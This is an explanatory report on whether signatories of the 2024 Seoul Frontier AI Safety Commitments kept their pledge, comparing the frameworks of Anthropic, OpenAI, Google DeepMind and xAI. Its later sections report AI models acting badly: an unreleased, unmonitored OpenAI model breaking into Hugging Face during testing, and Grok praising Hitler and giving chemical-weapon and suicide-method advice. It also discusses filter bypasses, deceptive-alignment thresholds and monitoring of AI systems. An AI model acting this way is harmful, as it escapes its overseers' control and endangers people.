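# Whether xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI and other signatories kept the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

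## What the companies promised in Seoul and who had published by the Paris summit

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge that sixteen AI companies made to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will detect severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do about them. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Four more companies signed three days before the Paris summit opened.

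The Seoul meeting followed one that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In its press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government said it was the first time so many companies from so many regions had accepted the same commitments on AI safety. The signatories included Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the owner of Facebook; Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot; Mistral AI of France; Naver and Samsung of South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu AI of China, now also known as Z.ai. Of the sixteen signatories, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks that day.

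### How a safety framework works

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes these frameworks as risk management policies that are meant to keep the dangers of advanced AI at an acceptable level and that mostly concern catastrophes from chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of control over an AI system. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the core of a framework is a list of dangerous capabilities, each with a level at which the company must act. The paper traces the general form, "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place", to the policy researcher Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about whether the danger is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

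Suppose a company sets this threshold in its framework: it will treat a model as dangerous once biology graduates can plan the production of a known pathogen at least twice as often with the model as with a search engine. Before release, the company recruits sixty graduates, gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and has experts mark the plans blind. Nine of the model group produce a workable plan, compared with three of the internet group. The model has crossed the threshold, so the company must add the safeguards it named in advance: a filter that blocks such requests, and tighter security around the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could run without any filter. Outside testers then get past the filter in an afternoon. The company holds the model back until it has a filter that works, and if it cannot build one, it never releases the model.

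A company can include every one of these steps and still weaken any of them. It can word the threshold so loosely that no result would count as crossing it, run a test too weak to reveal what the model can do, list safeguards that it "may" use, or keep the right to release the model anyway. Even a careful framework rests on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on this. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September.

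### The text of the pledge

The pledge has an opening undertaking and eight numbered paragraphs. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, contains the full text. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists only one change since publication, the addition of new companies on 7 February 2025.

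In the opening commitment, the companies agree to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with the numbered paragraphs, and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework" by the French summit. They also affirm good practices, with no deadline, such as adversarial testing, protecting unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and giving users ways to recognise AI-generated content.

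Paragraphs I to V cover risk management. In paragraph I, the companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking into account how well their safeguards work. In paragraph II, they promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, monitor how close each model is to a threshold, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They also agreed to define the thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments as appropriate. In paragraph III, they promised to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risk below the thresholds.

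Paragraph IV contains the most demanding promise. Companies must set out what they will do when a model reaches a risk threshold, and they may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. If no safeguard can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Because the promise covers development as well as release, a company cannot keep it just by withholding a dangerous model while training a stronger one. Paragraph V adds a duty to keep improving the tests, thresholds and safeguards.

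In paragraph VI, the companies promise to adhere to all of this, with named roles and enough resources. In paragraph VII, they promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement it, except where that would raise risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promise to share the withheld details with trusted parties such as governments. In paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that a company can satisfy this by explaining that no outsider takes part. He also regretted that the pledge contains nothing specific on companies' internal use of their own models, where he thought much of the risk might lie.

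The signatories said their approaches "may evolve in the future", and they must tell the public and give reasons when that happens. This lets a company change how it meets the commitments, but it is much less clear whether it lets a company withdraw one of them. The question became a practical one in February 2026, when, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

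The pledge has no provision for enforcement. It names no inspector or penalty, and it gives nobody the task of deciding whether a framework is good enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge but told the UK government that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, also welcomed it, calling it a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". An earlier voluntary promise already gave reason for caution. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the British government's testers that access. When the magazine asked the responsible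 ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Three tests of compliance

"Did the company keep its promise?" breaks down into three questions, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest test is whether the company published a framework by the Paris summit. The companies promised to publish "by" the summit, but the government's press release described the frameworks as coming "ahead of" it. A framework published on the opening day meets the pledge's wording but not the press release's.

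To pass the content test, a document must have what paragraphs I to VIII require, above all thresholds, safeguards tied to them, and conditions for stopping. METR's March 2025 comparison of twelve published documents gives a rough measure. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in eight, and conditions for halting development in seven. Only six had all three, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague threshold counted as much as a precise one.

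The third test, conduct, is whether the company does what its framework requires when a real model is ready and rivals are releasing theirs. This is the hardest to check because most of the evidence comes from the company itself, chiefly through model cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Stein-Perlman gave an early example. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o and announced that it had evaluated the model under its framework, but it had not published the scorecard of results that the framework promised. OpenAI was therefore behind on conduct, even though it was well ahead on timing, with a framework that had been public for five months.

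### Two gaps in the wording

The pledge covers only "frontier AI", which the signatories define as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a literal reading, few companies have such a model at any given time, and a model that qualifies in May may no longer qualify by December. A developer whose best system is a year behind the leaders could therefore argue that the pledge does not require it to assess its models, set thresholds or publish a framework.

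The literal wording allows that argument, but the rest of the pledge makes it look weak. Under paragraph II, a company monitors how close its models are to a threshold, which only makes sense for models that have not reached one. The governments announced that the companies would "each" publish a framework and described the sixteen as the most significant AI companies in the world, though no signatory had to accept that description. Smaller developers can also write a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published documents, mentions an example METR drafted for companies it calls "pre-frontier". A company that believed it was exempt could also have said publicly that this was its reason for not publishing.

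On the day the Paris summit opened, judging by the date in the file name, xAI (2025) posted an eight-page document marked "DRAFT". The company described it as a first iteration for "future models not currently in development" and left the final thresholds for a later version. The version without the draft label (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the deadline.

The pledge does not rule out drafts, and a strict rule against provisional documents would also exclude other companies. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 had "beta" in its file name, and the company moved to a second version only on 15 April 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of the non-profit's review of AI companies. Nobody disputes that OpenAI had a framework in 2023. Whether a document binds the models a company is actually building matters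 more than its label. OpenAI's beta met that test, while xAI's draft, by its own terms, did not. It is fairest to count xAI as having published on the last possible day, and to criticise the draft's emptiness when judging content.

### The twenty signatories

Stein-Perlman went through the pledge paragraph by paragraph that day and found that, before Seoul, only the three early publishers had done anything about thresholds, safeguards tied to them or procedures for stopping. Four companies joined later: Nvidia, the chip designer; Magic, a Californian start-up that builds AI to write code; and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported on Friday 7 February 2025 that they had joined, three days before the Paris summit began.

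The table takes its documents from METR's lists and its dates from the companies' own papers where they give one. NAVER (2024) dated its first edition 17 June 2024, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives December 2023. Anthropic's month comes from the version history in METR's *Published company policies*. "By March 2025" refers to the month of METR's comparison. Those documents had appeared by then, some of them earlier.

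| Company | Signed | Document | First published | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Early publisher |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Early publisher |
| Google DeepMind (signed as Google) | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | By 21 May 2024 | Early publisher |
| Naver | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 | Later publisher |
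| Meta | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | Later publisher |
| G42 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Later publisher |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Later publisher |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | Later publisher |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Later publisher |
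| xAI | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework | 10 February 2025 | Draft; version without that label 20 August 2025 |
| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of existing AI governance | By March 2025 | Not counted by METR |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework, for on-device AI | By March 2025 | Not counted by METR |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None | – | Non-publisher |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None | – | Non-publisher |
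| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | – | Non-publisher |
| Zhipu AI | May 2024 | None | – | Non-publisher |
| Magic | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Published |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Published |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | – | Non-publisher |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None | – | Non-publisher |

"None" refers to METR's lists during 2025. Ten of the original sixteen companies had a document that METR counts. Three of them had one before the pledge. Of the thirteen that did not, seven produced one, though xAI's was a draft. Magic and Nvidia, which signed later, bring the total to twelve of twenty.

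The total depends slightly on what is counted, falling to eleven of twenty without xAI's draft and rising to fourteen with IBM and Samsung. There is a case for including those two, because METR mentioned them in a March 2025 footnote as having published "similar documents" in response to Seoul. But METR's later explanation for leaving them out is convincing. The pledge is for a framework "focused on severe risks", whereas IBM summarised the governance it already had, without such a framework, and Samsung's document concerns AI that runs on its devices.

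METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), revised that December, still covered the same twelve companies as in March. In a paper for a June 2026 conference, Zhang and colleagues likewise counted eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, as not having published a safety policy.

METR has never counted more than ten of the original sixteen companies as having published, and at least two of those ten, Cohere and xAI, published in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver have a confirmed date before 2025. The claim that twelve of the sixteen had published by December 2024 is therefore wrong. It most likely comes from METR's December 2025 edition, which counted twelve out of all twenty signatories.

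The other mistake is the claim that xAI released its draft "at the Seoul summit" in February 2025. The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, and xAI released the draft at the time of the Paris summit. The confusion probably arises because xAI published it to meet a promise made in Seoul. Some accounts date the draft ten days later than others because METR links to a second copy from xAI (2025), which has 20 February in its file name.

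### How the Paris summit treated the deadline

France renamed the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover investment and economic opportunity. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet reported that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in time for the meeting. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, reported that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of company frameworks offsite, in hotels around the city. On the second day the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." The British and American governments declined to sign the closing statement, the British partly because they thought it did not deal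 adequately with national security.

All three authors wanted the summits to stay focused on safety, and their disappointment colours their tone, but they agree that the Paris summit, which was the deadline, had no session at which companies answered for the pledge. Companies that wanted to report did so independently, as OpenAI did on 7 February. Outsiders checked whether companies had kept the pledge. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, took 10 February as the due date and announced nine days later that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fulfilled every part of the commitment (The Midas Project, 2025).

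## The standard of comparison: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the natural standard for judging the other signatories because they had safety frameworks before the pledge existed, though Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024, only four days before the Seoul announcement. All three companies have rewritten their frameworks since the pledge, and some of the promises that another signatory could have copied in February 2025 are gone.

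### The frameworks in February 2025 and now

When the Paris summit opened, Anthropic was following version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had taken effect on 15 October 2024. The policy tied capability thresholds to "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Its thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and, for the first time, AI that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), issued in March, restated the policy's underlying promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

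OpenAI was still using its beta framework of December 2023. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would release nothing that presented more than a medium risk. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that the ratings could also limit development.

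Google DeepMind had replaced its framework six days before the summit. The original covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). Version 2.0 also addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*).

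The table lists those versions alongside the current ones, which are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version at the Paris summit | 2.0 (October 2024) | Beta (December 2023) | 2.0 (4 February 2025) |
| Current version | 3.4 (8 July 2026) | 2 (15 April 2025) | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
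| Risk areas now | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

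Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, and the latest that METR lists is 3.4. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

The three companies disagree on which risks belong in a framework. Anthropic's current thresholds do not cover cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, although METR listed CBRN weapons and cyber operations among the threats in Anthropic's 2025 policy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, on the grounds that it does not fit the company's definition of severe harm and needs society-wide solutions. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had added a threshold for harmful manipulation by September 2025.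 Only two subjects now have a threshold at all three companies: biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly specific about who decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, they need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Google DeepMind names no office or committee. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update overall but called its governance section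 "thin" and found limited external accountability.

### One biological threshold in all three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that might help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and release a known pathogen.

An AI system reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives people with such backgrounds meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could achieve with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Google DeepMind's "CBRN uplift level 1" if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in the company's reference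 scenarios.

None of these definitions contains a number, so each company must judge how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". Google DeepMind's would be the hardest for an outsider to check, because the answer depends on scenarios the company chose. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use strict baselines. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI, so neither can argue that its model falls below the threshold because a rival's chatbot already gives the same help.

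OpenAI then runs automated tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, to see what an attacker could get out of it. If the results pass a preset level, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study in a real laboratory. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert level designed to flag a model that may reach the threshold before its next full assessment.

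Under version 2.0, Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, or after six months of further improvements to a trained model. It had raised the limit from three months, saying the shorter interval forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. It says it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

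If the model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", which include classifiers that screen user requests and model answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security controls. OpenAI requires its "High" standard of security during development and of protection against misuse before an outside release. Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which starts from a standard by the research organisation RAND and adds defences against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups. Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

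In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard by removing sophisticated insiders from the attackers it must stop. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters, which is more likely to happen through a widely shared trick than through theft of the model. Google DeepMind tightened its security requirements in April 2026, partly to deal with insiders.

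The frameworks differ most over what happens if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI will not release a model at the "High" level until its safeguards are adequate, but it may continue developing the model under stricter security. It promises to halt development only at the "Critical" level, for example if a model can help an expert create a novel agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones, and only until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards for external release but explicitly not for internal use or further development, where it considers only security. Anthropic's earlier promise was the simplest, and the closest to paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge, because it covered both training and release.

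### Anthropic's retreat from an unconditional pause

Anthropic gave up that promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks the recommendations would keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This changes little in practice for the biological threshold above, since Anthropic says it will keep its present protections and expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. For more dangerous models, the company no longer promises to wait until it can meet the recommended standard.

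Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models. The argument is serious, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic also gave up the promise in anticipation of a situation that it concedes "has not yet arisen".

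An appendix sets out the three conditional commitments that remain. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that could be copied at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

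These commitments don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and some are more careful than others. Anthropic would then have no lead to give up, and not all of its competitors would be safe, so neither promise to delay would apply. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but this is a statement of intent and is weaker than the promise it replaced.

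The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish its risk reports and share unredacted copies with at least 200 employees. If a report covers a highly capable model and the company has withheld important parts of the report, at least one independent reviewer must see the full version and publish an assessment. These duties make the company more accountable than the earlier policy did. But the framework no longer contains the unconditional commitment to stop that paragraph IV of the pledge requires. METR credited Anthropic with conditions for halting development in its December 2025 comparison, but that comparison was based on the older version.

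### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had introduced its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. These terms are more restrictive than Fortune's report at the time suggested, which said the company would consider releasing a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

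Even in ordinary cases, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and the safeguards on them, when deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. None of the conditions above applies to that judgement, so a careless competitor could influence a release without OpenAI using the formal clause or announcing anything.

Google DeepMind has only this informal kind. It may conclude that a release adds little risk because similarly capable public models have few safeguards. It may also treat its security as adequate if it matches what others use for comparable models, even if it falls short of the level the company recommends. It does not promise to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of its rivals. It explains that some safeguards help society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. This is true of protection against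 the theft of model weights, since a thief will steal from the least secure company, but less true of filters on a public chatbot, which stop at least some of that company's own users from misusing it.

All three companies thus set their thresholds without regard to competitors but take competitors into account when deciding how to act on them. The Seoul pledge makes no exception for competitors' conduct. The test in paragraph IV is whether the risk from a company's model stays below its threshold.

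OpenAI said it revised its Preparedness Framework (PF) in 2025 because it wanted tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, and because it expected models to become capable of severe harm soon, so that safety would depend on safeguards rather than on the models' weakness. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that OpenAI never says how sure it must be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

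### Lapses in reporting and monitoring

Google's best-known lapse came on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Google called the release experimental, though the public could use it, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

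The pledge sets no date for a model card, so the delay did not breach an explicit deadline. The stronger complaint concerns paragraph VII, which promises public transparency. For three weeks, people used the model while nobody outside the company could see whether it had approached a threshold. The "experimental" label is also a poor excuse under Google DeepMind's current framework, which promises an assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, with an exception for low-risk cases such as deployment to a small number of trusted testers.

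OpenAI, which had already missed its promise of a scorecard for GPT-4o, had a more serious failure in 2026. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the pledge, companies assess risks during training "as appropriate", and an assessment was clearly appropriate here.

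It is also disputed whether OpenAI kept the staff to carry out its framework. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, the change is relevant to paragraph VI, in which signatories promised to assign roles and sufficient resources.

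### What happened when models reached the thresholds

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it had to apply the strictest part of its framework for the first time. At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

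After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. It also added monitoring that uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, judged the company's new safeguards sufficient for release, and said that access to the most advanced cyber capabilities would at first be limited to a group of testers.

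Those delays were costly, and OpenAI reported them openly, so its framework clearly affected what it did. It is doubtful that the company followed the instruction to the letter, because some development of Astra continued while the new requirements were still being worked out. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a revision on 18 August, after the first warning about Astra, but no new version appears to have followed by early December. The safeguards for its most dangerous category of model are therefore described in blog posts and are still missing from the framework.

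Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for automated AI research shortly before it had to decide whether it had crossed that threshold. The threshold includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself plausibly helped to cause. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. Under the July revision, a dramatic speedup of research by AI does not count if overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons, because the threshold is supposed to capture the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration.

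That explanation is reasonable, but the change made the threshold harder to cross at an awkward moment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is the best support for the charge that the early publishers relax their commitments as their models approach the thresholds. Anthropic had made similar changes before. In 2024 it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without help to a "checkpoint", after concluding that the original level did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint prompts more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but no longer triggers those safeguards automatically.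 In 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

The charge is only partly fair. Companies wrote their first thresholds with little idea of how the tests would work, and in paragraph V of the pledge they promised to keep improving them. Anthropic also records each change with its reasons, as the pledge requires. On 10 November 2026, it declared that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had published a model card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

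Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could not continue training or deploying a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. Under the current policy, the declaration leads mainly to security projects, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, and outside review. It leads to a delay only if one of the appendix's conditions also holds. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models that month so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause applies to general release, whereas the promise Anthropic gave up in February also covered training.

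## xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Its Grok models run a chatbot and answer users publicly on X, Musk's social network. SpaceX, his rocket company, has since acquired xAI, which has operated as SpaceXAI since July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The legal entity is still xAI LLC, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* uses the two names interchangeably.

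xAI has issued four versions of its safety framework, and each one changed what the company promised. The "risk owners" in the table are staff who answer for a particular kind of risk. No version names the person or committee that approves a release.

| Version | Risk areas | Published thresholds | Main safeguards | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use; loss of control | Placeholders only | Refusal training, "circuit breakers" and filters, all optional | Risk owners, not yet appointed |
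| 20 August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions below 1 in 20; lies on the MASK honesty test below 1 in 2 | Refusal training, system prompts, filters | Unnamed risk owners |
| 30 December 2025 | The same, with a broader definition of catastrophe | The same two | The same, plus a review before wide internal use | Unnamed risk owners, who also audit compliance |
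| 30 June 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None | The same, plus monitoring of released models and a wider security goal | Unnamed risk owners |

### The February 2025 draft

xAI's draft framework applied only to models "not currently in development", which excluded Grok 4, the company's main release of 2025. Grok 4 began training in about September 2024, according to the dates xAI (2025) attached to its December framework. Grok 4.1, which began training in about May 2025, is the first listed model the draft could have covered.

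For malicious use, xAI listed six public benchmarks, with a placeholder instead of a threshold for each. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses, the entry is "X% (e.g. 15%)". Expert virologists average 22.1 per cent on that test, and the best models of January 2025 had reached 35.4 per cent. Existing models had already passed the suggested limit on four of the six benchmarks, and for the other two the draft gives only human scores.

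A limit that existing models already exceed is useless as an early warning. It makes more sense as a cap on what Grok may score with its safeguards on. The end of the draft supports that reading, since it treats safeguards as adequate only if Grok's performance stays within the thresholds. With real numbers, this would have been a strict rule, but the draft also allowed xAI to release a model that missed a threshold if the expected benefits outweighed the risks.

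In the draft, xAI wrote that it might train Grok to refuse harmful requests, screen questions and answers with filters, or use circuit breakers, which interrupt the internal activity that leads to a harmful answer. It planned to appoint one risk owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If it learned of an imminent catastrophe, the company said it would alert the police, cut off the users involved and temporarily shut the system down. It made no promise to stop developing a model, which paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge requires.

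xAI reissued the draft ten days later with one change of substance. Grok could now answer an otherwise forbidden request if the information was already easy to find, for example through an internet search. Both versions promised an update within three months.

### Grok 4 and the missing safety report

Counting from the first draft, the update was due by 10 May 2025. xAI missed that date, and in July it released Grok 4 with neither a finished framework nor a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either, and did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a report existed. The timing was especially poor because, just before the release, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts for which xAI later apologised.

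Safety researchers at two rival companies objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI also had reporting problems, but argued that they at least assessed their models before release and documented their findings. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called the affair "completely irresponsible". He complained that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that outsiders could not tell whether it had received any safety training. Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that Dan Hendrycks, who was advising xAI on safety, called it "false" to claim the company had run no tests of dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

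Marks and Barak worked for competitors, as Barak pointed out, but their main complaint, that no report existed, was correct and easy to verify. Hendrycks was responding to a different accusation, that xAI had done no testing. His reply is plausible because the model card xAI eventually published contains a full set of results. But the card does not give dates for the tests, so it does not show whether xAI ran all of them before the release, as paragraph I of the pledge requires.

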